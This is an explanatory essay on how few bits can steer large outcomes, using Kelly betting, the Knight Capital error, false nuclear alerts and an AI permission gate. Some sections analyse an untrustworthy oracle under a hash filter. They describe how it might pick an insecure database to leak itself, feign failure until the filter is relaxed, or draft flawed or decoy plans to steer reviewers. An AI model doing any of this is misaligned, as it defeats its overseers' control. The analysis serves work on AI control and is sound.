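The information rate still limits growth when the wire makes errors. If one tip in ten is wrong, the gambler following Kelly's formulas bets 80 percent of the current fortune on each game. Over a long series, the fortune grows by a factor of about 1.45 per game, which is 2 raised to the power of 0.53, the number of bits of information the wire conveys per game. Betting the whole fortune would multiply its expected value by 1.8 per game, the same factor as for the noisy flood forecast, but the gambler would lose everything at the first wrong tip.

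Kelly knew that this link between bits and money depends on reinvestment, and described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Each perfect tip is then worth one dollar, and his fortune grows by one dollar a week. If the weekly allowance were $1 billion, each tip would be worth $1 billion. Kelly had also considered a more general approach, which rates how bad each possible error is. Those ratings would usually depend on things outside the communication system, as they do for the rowing club and the hospital, so Kelly could not equate their average with Shannon's information rate. He set the approach aside because it fits almost any human activity and so seemed too general to explain much about communication.

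### Precise arrangements and large changes

Limiting output length does put a hard limit on an agent's detailed control. *Interface bound agents #3*, a blog post by billjackson7, uses control theory to argue that intelligence can't make up for a narrow output channel. If the channel carries one bit per second, the agent can make at most one bit per second of directed change to its surroundings.

For example, suppose a robot has to place ten objects on chosen squares of an 8-by-8 grid. Each position needs two 3-bit coordinates, so the whole arrangement takes 60 bits, and at one bit per second the robot needs at least a minute. If vibration makes the objects drift off their squares within about ten seconds, the robot can never get all ten into place, no matter how intelligent it is. The doubling bound gives a similar answer. If random signals would make all 2^60 arrangements equally likely,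 ten seconds of chosen signals can raise the chance of the intended one to at most 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. The data-rate theorem in control theory is a related result about holding unstable systems steady.

billjackson7 applies the argument to the fear that an AI could talk people into anything. Conversation carries perhaps a few hundred bits per second each way, while the intended action may be hours or days off. In the meantime the person drifts like the objects on the grid, for instance because friends say to stop. This is a fair reason to doubt step-by-step control of a mind through a narrow channel. It has less force for someone who already faces a choice between two actions and is waiting for a yes or no, because there is nothing left to steer. The post also admits to having been loose about nonlinear systems, where a small push can have an effect out of all proportion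 to its size.

Suppose the robot only has to move every object off its starting square. If the objects land at random, each has 63 chances in 64 of landing on a new square, and all ten do so with probability 0.85. This change affects every object on the grid, but a goal that 85 percent of all arrangements satisfy takes less than a quarter of a bit to specify. One signal that makes the table shake would probably achieve it, and the vibration in the original example achieves it without a signal.

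Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an exact measure of optimization, which *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) summarises. It uses the fraction of all possible states that are at least as good, by the optimizer's own preferences, as the state it achieved. The number of bits of optimization is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that fraction, so a fraction of one half is 1 bit and a fraction of 1 in 2^60 is 60 bits.

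The measure depends on how rare a result is among the alternatives, not on how much it changes or how much anyone cares about it. A precise arrangement is rare, so it takes many bits to bring about unless the receiver already has a description of it. A large change doesn't have to be rare. On an evening when the director will follow the forecast, half the possible outputs lead to the patients being moved and half lead to them staying, so either result takes one bit to bring about.

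### The choice of database

In that post, Fischer proposes a safety method based on this kind of counting. An untrustworthy oracle searches for a solution to a problem, and a program checks whether the solution is acceptable. Let A be the number of acceptable solutions and D the number of those that are dangerous because they also serve a hidden aim of the oracle. Fischer assumes that D is far smaller than A, since a solution that also works as a plan for taking over the world must be extremely rare.

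The user picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible solution one of m values, and accepts only solutions with the value 0. Each solution passes this filter with probability 1/m. If D of the A acceptable solutions are dangerous, the chance that any dangerous one passes is at most D/m, while about A/m acceptable ones should remain. With invented figures of A = 2^100, D = 2^40 and m = 2^70, the chance that any dangerous solution passes is at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion, and the oracle still has about a billion acceptable ones to choose from. The doubling bound gives the same figure. A random acceptable solution is dangerous with probability 2^−60, and a free choice among 2^30 solutions can multiply this by at most 2^30.

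The guarantee is useful only if a random acceptable solution is likely to be safe, and in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, gwern denied that it would be. Computer systems are insecure by default, gwern argued, so most acceptable plans would have a security hole. In gwern's scenario, someone asks the oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and two popular ones, MongoDB and PostgreSQL, would do equally well. MongoDB had a history of unsafe default settings. *It's the Data, Stupid!*, an article from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, reported that older relational databases such as PostgreSQL came with fairly secure defaults and MongoDB didn't. If nobody monitors this single binary choice, the oracle can use that one bit to pick MongoDB every time, which turns a common weakness into a nearly certain one. The reasons it gives for the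 choice are all true, so the users approve the plan, and outsiders soon copy the oracle itself from the open database.

Another commenter replied that gwern had given the oracle an important bit rather than a random one, and that selecting an important bit takes far more than one bit of selection. If the filter leaves two solutions, the oracle can choose between those two complete plans, but it can't change whichever detail it likes. In a plan with a thousand binary details, choosing which one to change takes about ten bits by itself. Fischer agreed, and remarked that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

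The reply works much better for rare flaws than for common ones. Suppose that half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, and that those plans leak while the rest do not. If the oracle chooses between two random plans, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one leaks, so gwern's near certainty was too high for one bit of this kind. With four plans the chance is 94 percent, and with eight it is 99.6 percent. Choosing among eight plans takes three bits, which is more than one but hardly "far more". If only one plan in a million contains the flaw, the oracle needs about 20 bits to have an even chance of finding one. The two sides disagreed about both the counting and how common dangerous plans are. Another commenter doubted Fischer's assumption for the most ambitious tasks, because a plan that could change the course of history would probably involve technology that could also take over the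 world.

Fischer replied to gwern that leaks of this sort are an ordinary security problem, which the users could prevent by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. Fischer also argued that removing the hostile selection is valuable even if ordinary mistakes remain. Gwern responded that people had already connected language models to the internet, so even a neutral oracle would be dangerous.

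A commenter whom gwern calls Lucius worried that the oracle can also choose which questions to answer. Each reply or refusal adds one bit, and Lucius wondered whether an oracle could conquer the world with a kilobyte of such bits. Fischer thought the danger might be even greater if the oracle could lead users to ask many questions or relax the filter. It might claim to find nothing until they had lowered m far enough to let a dangerous solution through.

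The objection about important bits is much weaker when the oracle answers only yes or no. In Fischer's set-up, the oracle has to search for a plan in which the weak point happens to favour it, and the filter makes that search hard. A user who asks "Should we use MongoDB?" has already picked one detail out of the thousand and let the oracle decide it. The user supplied the ten bits needed to pick that detail, so they don't count towards the length of the answer.

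## Bits that choose between prepared plans

A receiver who already holds detailed plans can supply far more than ten bits. The hospital's evacuation file might list which ward leaves first, which ambulance takes which road, and which patients need a ventilator on the way. If the file is a million bits long, the forecaster can still select all of it with one symbol, instead of sending a million-bit message, because the director already has it.

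### How a shared list works

The sender and receiver agree in advance on a numbered list of plans. The sender then transmits only a number, and the receiver looks up that plan and carries it out, supplying the detail the message lacked. Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, mentions someone choosing from a set of standard birthday telegrams. If the telegraph office keeps 16 of these greetings, four bits are enough to send any of them, however long the text.

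The description length of a plan is the length of the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct it exactly. Its conditional description length is the length of the shortest message that would do for a receiver who already holds some other material. If that material is a numbered list of M plans, and the receiver knows that the message will be an index into it, then for any plan on the list:

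conditional description length ≤ log₂ M, rounded up to a whole bit

If the list holds two plans of a million bits each, naming one takes 1 bit. If it holds 1,024 such plans, naming one takes 10 bits. The length of the plans doesn't affect how many bits are needed to name one.

The last message can be this short only because someone delivered the list of plans earlier. If two plans of a million bits each can't be compressed and have nothing in common, delivering both takes two million bits, and the receiver will never use half of them. Sometimes the list is already public knowledge. In gwern's scenario, MongoDB and PostgreSQL were both available to anyone, so one bit could add an entire database program to the plan.

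A k-bit message still has only 2^k values, so the sender can lead a given receiver to at most 2^k different courses of action. The sender also can't choose a plan that isn't on the list, change a plan, or combine two of them. If the best response to tonight's flood is to carry the patients upstairs, but the director has prepared only for full evacuation and for staying put, neither a yes nor a no will get the patients upstairs.

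These limits depend on which plans are on the list. An entry such as "connect the system to the hospital's computers and follow its instructions" would let a single bit open a channel for instructions of any length.

### Two historical signals

On 16 April 1775, Paul Revere agreed on a code with a Colonel Conant and some other gentlemen in Charlestown, across the river from Boston. Revere's friends would show two lanterns in the steeple of the North Church if the British troops left Boston by water, and one if they left by land. Revere explained in *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary*, written about 1798, that they wanted a signal because they feared a messenger would have trouble crossing the river or getting over Boston Neck.

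The troops moved two nights later, and two lanterns were hung for less than a minute, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Old North Church*. The choice between one lantern and two is one bit. A dark steeple was a third possible signal, which raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The lanterns could not convey how many soldiers were coming or what they were after.

Conant's party saw the signal. Revere then arrived by boat, told them what was happening and borrowed a horse. In Medford he woke the captain of the minutemen (militia who had agreed to turn out at short notice). He then warned almost every household from there to Lexington, where the shooting began when the troops arrived.

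The lanterns are weaker evidence for the power of one bit than their fame suggests. Revere got through soon afterwards with a much fuller message, and his letter doesn't mention anything that the Charlestown men did because of the lanterns alone. The lanterns may have changed little compared with sending no signal. Their expected effect was larger, because British patrols might have stopped every messenger, and a patrol did catch Revere later that night on the road to Concord.

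The French Resistance depended more heavily on its list. According to We Are The Mighty's *The poem that launched D-Day for the French Resistance*, some groups had secret pads of phrases with their meanings, which they checked against the phrases the BBC read out most nights. German listeners heard the same phrases but had to guess their meanings. West writes in an article on the broadcasts that most of the messages were bogus, and that only a few of the hundreds sent in the months before the invasion were related to it.

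On 1 June 1944 the BBC broadcast the first three lines of Paul Verlaine's poem "Chanson d'automne". This meant that the invasion of France would start within two weeks, according to Wikipedia's *Chanson d'automne*. The next three lines, broadcast on 5 June, meant that it would start within 48 hours and that sabotage should begin, especially on the railways. By another account, the broadcasts were for a single network called Ventriloquist, whose members sabotaged railways behind Normandy and Brittany without knowing how much depended on them.

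Here the message was longer than it needed to be. Each evening, a group waiting for its phrase learned only whether the phrase had come, so a plain "yes" could have replaced the line about a heart wounded "with a monotonous languor". The saboteurs had already chosen their targets, and the poem could not have redirected them to a bridge they hadn't prepared for.

### Wentworth's conjecture

John Wentworth, who studies the mathematics of agents, asked whether leverage of this kind has a strict limit. The conjecture was that observing N additional bits lets a system perform at most N additional bits of optimization. "Optimization" here means control over the outcome. To measure it, someone gives the system a random goal, the system acts, and an onlooker tries to infer the goal from the outcome alone. The number of bits the onlooker can learn about the goal is the number of bits of optimization.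 A system that can reliably produce whichever of 1,024 outcomes the goal calls for performs 10 bits of optimization.

This makes the system a sender, its action an input to a noisy channel, and the outcome the channel's output. A channel's capacity is the most information per use that can get through it reliably. The conjecture then becomes:

capacity if the sender sees the observation − capacity if not ≤ entropy of the observation

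An oracle's answer is an observation in this sense. The hospital director sees the forecast and then acts.

A simple case makes the conjecture plausible. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, and a player chooses whether to turn it over without looking. The final face is heads half the time whatever the player does, so the player has no control. A player who sees the coin first can produce heads or tails at will, so observing one bit adds one bit of control.

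A channel that requires a password disproves the conjecture. Suppose the channel carries a million-bit message if the sender attaches the correct 50-bit password, and outputs only zeros otherwise. The password is random and changes with each use. A sender who has to guess it succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per use. Seeing the password raises this to a million bits, whereas the conjecture allowed a gain of only 50 bits.

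In another counterexample, the sender observes only one bit. The channel accepts an n-bit number and transmits only even numbers when a hidden bit is 0 and only odd numbers when it is 1. Otherwise it outputs zero. A sender who sees the hidden bit always picks a number of the right kind, which uses one binary digit and leaves n − 1 for the message. A sender who doesn't see it loses half the messages and gets only about n/2 bits through. For n = 2,000, observing the hidden bit adds about 999 bits per use of the channel.

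Information theorists already knew this result. Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, based on work first presented in 2005, uses almost the same odd-and-even channel to prove that there is no upper limit on how much capacity one bit given to the sender can add. With about a million possible inputs (2^20), the capacity rises from 10 bits to 19, and the gain grows with the number of inputs.

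Jafar also proved that one bit given to the receiver adds at most one bit. The receiver can use it only to interpret an output that has already arrived, while a sender can use it to change the input. If the hidden bit is random each time, a sender who learns all its past values but not the present one gains nothing.

### Where the conjecture holds

A commenter thought the password example felt like a cheat, because a world that generally worked this way would contain magic, with a short formula or gesture producing massive results. With ordinary noise, a bit of help has a much smaller effect. *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (Merhav, 2020) describes a result by Lapidoth and Marti for channels that add random Gaussian noise to a signal, a standard model of radio. A helper sees the noise in advance and describes it to the sender at a limited rate, and the channel's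 capacity rises by exactly that rate. If the signal is three times as powerful as the noise, the channel carries 1 bit per symbol without help and 2 bits per symbol with 1 bit of help per symbol.

So whether a few bits can unlock many depends on what receives them. Gaussian noise blurs every input in the same way, but a lock blocks nearly all inputs and lets one kind through completely. Locks may be rare in nature, but people make them on purpose. For example, a hospital acts as a lock when it won't move its patients until a forecast arrives. An oracle's yes or no usually goes to a receiver like this, so the commenter's point limits the counterexample less than it seems to.

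A version of the conjecture holds everywhere if control means reducing uncertainty about the state of a system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without it + information observed

The hidden coin reaches this limit exactly. A player who can see the coin can always leave it heads up, which removes one bit of entropy, compared with none for a player who can't see it.

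A lock also obeys the theorem, but only because of how the baseline is defined. Suppose that the correct 50-bit password wipes a memory of a million random bits to zeros. A controller that sees the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while one that guesses blindly removes almost nothing. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the baseline, the theorem's middle term, as the best result without observation from any starting distribution. In one such distribution, the password is already fixed at a known value. A blind controller can then wipe the memory, so the baseline is already a million bits and the limit is a million and fifty. The theorem therefore allows a controller that sees the 50-bit password to remove about a million more bits of entropy than a blind guess would.

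### What the world must already contain

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepted that there is no upper limit but asked what has to be in place for a lock to work. The post models the world as a long tape of bits, and the laws of nature as a fixed series of logical operations on it. The operations must be reversible, because physics at the smallest scale doesn't erase information. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others.

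Even this small lock, when built from one common type of reversible gate, needs three gates and two spare bits that start in known states. The lock leaves the spare bits scrambled, so it can't reuse them, and dr s compares them to fuel.

The actor also has to know the rules. Specifying a position on a tape of 2^30 bits takes 30 bits. A lock that swaps in a million-bit message one bit at a time needs four positions for each bit, so a full list of its operations is 120 million bits long, far more than the million bits of control it provides. But the operations follow a regular pattern, and by dr s's formula an instruction to repeat the same step along the message takes only about 140 bits. Actual laws of nature are regular in this way, which is why people can do a lot with little knowledge.

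Knowledge of the tape also goes out of date. If the actor doesn't know some of the operations, each of those may alter a bit it was relying on, and the number of bits still known falls exponentially. An evacuation plan similarly goes out of date as roads close and staff leave. A "yes" will still select the plan, but the results may not be what the planners intended.

### Does the leverage belong to whoever built the switch?

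A commenter on dr s's post objected that the person who uses a switch gets credit for work done by the person who built it. For example, one button might open a thousand doors at once or close them all. A thousand doors have 2^1000 possible arrangements of open and closed. Whoever wired the doors together ruled out all but two of those arrangements, which took 999 bits. Pressing the button or leaving it alone chooses between the remaining two, which takes 1 bit.

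The arithmetic is right, and it is a good way to decide who designed the outcome. Similarly, the hospital's planners, rather than the forecaster, deserve nearly all the credit for a smooth evacuation.

Control over whether the plan runs is a separate matter, and q × S measures it. Suppose the building is on fire with people behind the doors. If the doors open only when someone presses the button, q is 1 and S is the number of people who would otherwise die. The builder's 999 bits don't reduce either number.

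The effects of the builder and the presser don't have to add up to the total. Nobody could have opened the doors in time without the wiring, and the wiring would have done nothing without the press. Each of them saved everyone, compared with what would have happened if that person hadn't acted, so the builder's large effect doesn't mean the presser's was tiny.

The objection is stronger when the builder keeps some control. If the hospital's planners can cancel an evacuation after a yes, the pass-through probability q falls. The builder also decides who sends the bit, and in 1775 Revere chose a friend. The friend had no say in what the lanterns meant, and if he was honest, the number he showed depended on the British troops' route. He had control only in that he could show the wrong number. That possibility is hardly worth considering with a friend, but it is the main concern with an AI system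 whose aims are unknown.

### When the system wrote the options

The sender may also write the plans. Suppose the director asks the forecasting system in spring to draft two evacuation plans, and on the night of the flood the system chooses between them. Its output that night is one bit, but it also wrote the two million bits of plans that determine what that bit means.

Suppose one in a million of the evacuation plans the staff might write contains a flaw that would serve a hostile system, and that no reviewer would notice the flaw. The table gives the highest chance that the hospital carries out a flawed plan.

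| Who drafts the two plans | Who chooses between them | Highest chance of a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| The staff | A coin flip | 1 in a million |
| The staff | The system | about 2 in a million |
| The system | A coin flip | 100% |
| The system | The system | 100% |

Limiting the system to one bit protects the hospital very well when the staff write the plans, but not when the system writes them, because it can put the flaw in both. If it does, replacing only its final answer with a coin flip would suggest that it has no influence, because the chance of getting a flawed plan is 100 percent either way. Measuring its whole influence requires a baseline that replaces the drafts as well.

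Including the drafts, the system has sent 2,000,001 bits, so the doubling bound rules out nothing. Review helps, but it has to be very reliable to compensate. If reviewers catch the flaw nine times in ten and then discard both plans, the chance of a flawed plan is still one in ten, a hundred thousand times higher than when choosing between the staff's own plans by coin flip.

A system can also steer the choice without hiding a flaw. It can draft a sensible plan that it prefers and an obviously bad one, so that the director picks the sensible plan without asking the system anything, and the system's final output is zero bits long.

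## Bits that act as triggers

A trigger is a signal that releases energy, money or commitments that somebody put in place in advance. For example, a single "yes" can select a hospital's evacuation plan, but the evacuation relies on people who have already written the plan, fueled the ambulances and put drivers on call.

A mousetrap is a simple trigger. Whoever sets it stores energy in the spring, a catch holds the spring back, and the light pressure of a mouse's foot releases the catch. The spring supplies the force of the blow, so a heavier mouse wouldn't be hit harder. Every trigger likewise has something stored, a gate that holds it back, and a weak signal that opens the gate.

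The signal can be extremely weak. Erasing one bit of memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. One kiloton of TNT releases about 4 × 10^12 joules, more than 10^33 times as much. Real electronics use far more than the minimum, but even a firing signal of one joule would supply less than a trillionth of the energy of the blast, with the rest coming from the explosive. Estimating the stakes S therefore requires examining the stored energy, because its size can't be inferred from the signal.

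A trigger is more dangerous if it has no second check, because the pass-through probability q is then close to 1. So is a fast one, which leaves no time to check or to notice a mistake halfway. If the release is also irreversible, a later correction can't undo the harm. A detonation is too fast to interrupt and can't be reversed, whereas a director who orders an evacuation and learns five minutes later that the forecast was wrong can still call the ambulances back.

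### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a yes/no setting (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and never retested the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers,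 so the same bit selected the new function on those seven and Power Peg on the eighth.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many had gone through. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The trigger could have such a large effect because Knight had enough capital and a direct connection to the exchanges.

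Several things might have stopped the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't halt the router. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitor. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so a "yes" activated Power Peg on those as well.

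The speed of the trading can't fully explain the loss, because forty-five minutes is long enough to disconnect a machine. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

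### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency held a missile drill. The officer who sent the alert later stated in writing that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise, exercise, exercise", and so believed the threat was real. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, the officer picked the live alert at 8:07 a.m. from a menu that held both live and test templates. The officer then answered yes to the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

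People across Hawaii received a message that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter at once. Maui Now quoted Senator Brian Schatz as saying that one person's error had sent more than a million and a half people "into a tail spin". The error could have this effect because the alert network was already in place and the public was ready to believe its messages.

Unlike Knight's router, the alert software had a second check, but the same person who chose to send the alert also confirmed it. Such a prompt can catch a mistaken click, but it is much less likely to stop an officer who wrongly believes a missile is coming, because that officer will be sure about sending the alert. According to iNFOnews.ca, the FCC's final report criticised the agency for not requiring a second officer to confirm an alert. The report also found that frequent drills, six in the previous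 eight days, had made a false alert more likely.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency realised very quickly that its alert was a mistake but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, as the FCC's Lisa Fowlkes told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018). The first official correction on social media came after 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency had templates for sending an alert but no plan for withdrawing one, and this, rather than the technology, made the error hard to reverse.

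Fowlkes reported widespread panic and warned that the false alert had made later alerts less credible. If fewer people take shelter next time, the false alert will have lowered q for a real warning. The agency has since required two people to approve every test and live alert.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

The US nuclear arsenal was the largest store in any of these cases. In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, sent four false warnings of a large Soviet attack.

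| Date | What the displays showed | What followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | 10 fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Officers judged it false in under six minutes |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at one command centre and 9,000 at another | No alert | The displays cleared within seconds |
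| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 | Bomber crews started their engines, and a Pacific airborne command post took off | The bomber alert ended after 33 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles | Bomber crews started their engines | The bomber alert ended after 17 minutes |

The first warning came from software that was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers. Its output somehow crossed into the live displays. Newspapers blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was at fault.

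The false missile warnings of 1980 came from a faulty chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command centres a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and showed nothing, so its staff couldn't see what they were sending. NORAD later switched to a test message with no missile counts.

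The pass-through probability q of these warnings depended on the action. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so q was close to 1 for starting the engines unless the display cleared within seconds. But q was far lower for launching nuclear weapons, because satellites and radars gave the officers independent evidence and a launch required several more decisions. In November 1979, officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars didn't support the warning, according to the defense secretary's account to President Carter (forwarded in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

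Officers assessed possible attacks in three levels of conference. The lowest was for duty officers, the next brought in senior commanders, and the highest included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences at the lowest level from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 at that level about possible threats to North America. Only four conferences reached the middle level, and none had ever reached the highest. Two of the four followed NORAD's computer errors, one followed a radar's misreading of a falling rocket body, and one followed a real Soviet training launch.

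Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June warnings had not brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. The counts suggest that q is low, but not how low. If each of the 147 possible threats had had a 2 percent chance of leading to a conference with the president, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance that none did. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, because officers would have been quicker to believe them. So q may be highest in those situations.

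People also took longer to stop these alerts than the evidence required. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June minute by minute. The officers could see from the start that no sensor had detected a launch, and they were soon convinced that the data were false. They still moved up to the middle level of conference 24 minutes after the first false reading. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to end the incident and inform everyone, which the 2023 paper calls "way too generous". The conference itself then triggered the takeoff of the Pacific command post, whose procedures tied takeoff to that kind of conference, as the Department of Defense told the president in *False Missile Alert* (1980).

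The direct costs were small compared with the possible harm. The United States spent $16 million on a separate test facility after the 1979 warning, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". Suppose, for illustration, that a false warning had one chance in a million of starting a war that would kill 100 million people. Each false warning would then cause 100 expected deaths, even though nearly all of them would pass without a war.

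Some triggers can also respond to the absence of a signal. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which the National Security Archive contrasts with the American arrangements, could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. A broken telephone line could therefore help meet the conditions for a launch. Once they were met, a few officers in a bunker could have sent the launch orders.

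### A yes-or-no gate for AI agents

AI models now decide whether some actions may go ahead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a separate AI model checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first stage that gives a one-word answer, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. After a "no", the action runs at once. After a "yes", the model checks the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

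In this system a "no" lets the action run, so missing a danger is the worse mistake. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the task. The first stage therefore favours blocking. By itself it blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which count as harmless in the test, and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage reviews only "yes" answers and can overturn them, so adding it can only make the system more permissive. It reduced false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

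With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the gate and 10 of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the gate would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and let 1.7 dangerous ones through. The 40 retries hardly matter. The harm from the dangerous actions depends on what the agent can reach, which might be a scratch file or a company's main database. In one incident at Anthropic, the gate stopped an agent that was about to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

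The alternative, human approval, worked badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the requests they see. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5 percent of the time. Most testers therefore failed as a second check, much like the officer in Hawaii who had to confirm the alert.

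Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes. The developer Simon Willison also considers auto mode better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

### How often a one-in-a-million error happens

The number of false alarms depends on how many checks are made as well as on the error rate. Suppose an automatic gauge checks the river 1,000 times a day, and a yes starts the hospital's evacuation. If the gauge gives a false yes once in a million checks, it will raise a false alarm every 1,000 days on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 percent in a year and 97 percent in ten years. At the coding gate's error rate of 0.4 percent, the gauge would average four false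 alarms a day.

The expected loss from false alarms is

loss per day = checks per day × false-positive rate × q × loss if the action follows

Here q is the chance that a false yes leads to the action, assuming the action wouldn't happen otherwise. In the hospital example, an unnecessary evacuation kills 2 patients. If every yes leads to an evacuation, the expected loss is 0.002 lives a day, or about 0.7 a year. The table applies the same calculation to financial losses, still with one false alarm every 1,000 days.

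| Chance that the action follows a false alarm | Expected daily loss if the action costs $10,000 | Expected daily loss if it costs $10 million | Expected daily loss if it costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 cents | $100 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | a tenth of a cent | $1 | $1,000 |

Most of the gauge's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is one in a million. If the river floods once in 30 years and the gauge never misses a flood, there will be about 11 false alarms for every real one, so an alarm means an 8 percent chance of a flood. That is still above the hospital's action threshold of 5 percent, so the director should evacuate.

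Showing that an error rate is this low is also hard. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million harmless checks without a false alarm. At 1,000 checks a day, that would take more than eight years. A clean record over 10,000 checks would rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate there could still be a false alarm every three or four days.

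Real errors often come in clusters. The same chip produced NORAD's false warnings of 3 and 6 June, and the same missing update affected all 212 of Knight's orders. A shared cause can also defeat a second check. Two checks that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail only once in a million times if their errors are independent, but they may fail together once in a thousand times if both rely on the same faulty gauge. In that case, q for a false alarm from the gauge will be close to 1 despite the second check.

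## How chaotic systems amplify small changes

A chaotic system can turn a tiny change into a large one because its ordinary motion keeps moving nearby states further apart. Unlike the effect of a trigger, this amplification doesn't have to be set up in advance.

The simplest example is the doubling map. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crossed the binary point. Repeating these two steps turns 0.1011 into 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1.

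Suppose that two copies of x differ only in the 30th binary digit. The difference is 2^−30, or about one part in a billion, which is too small for any ordinary instrument to detect. After 29 steps, that digit has moved to the front, so one copy lies in the lower half of the range and the other in the upper half.

The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who knew all the digits of x could predict every step. But someone who knows only the first 30 digits can predict the leading digit up to step 29 and can only guess after that, because each extra step of prediction requires measuring one more digit.

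### How fast a gap grows

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which two nearly identical states of a chaotic system move apart. While the gap between them is small, it grows roughly exponentially:

gap at time t ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

Solving for t gives the time that the gap needs to reach a given size:

t ≈ ln(final gap / initial gap) / λ

The gap in the doubling map doubles at each step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A gap of 2^−30 reaches one half after ln(2^29) / ln 2 = 29 steps, as the digits showed. Growth then stops, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't get much further apart.

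Because the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the initial gap, making the gap 1,000 times smaller adds only about ten doublings (ln 1,000 / ln 2). A change of one part in a trillion therefore takes about 39 steps to reach one half, compared with 29 for one part in a billion.

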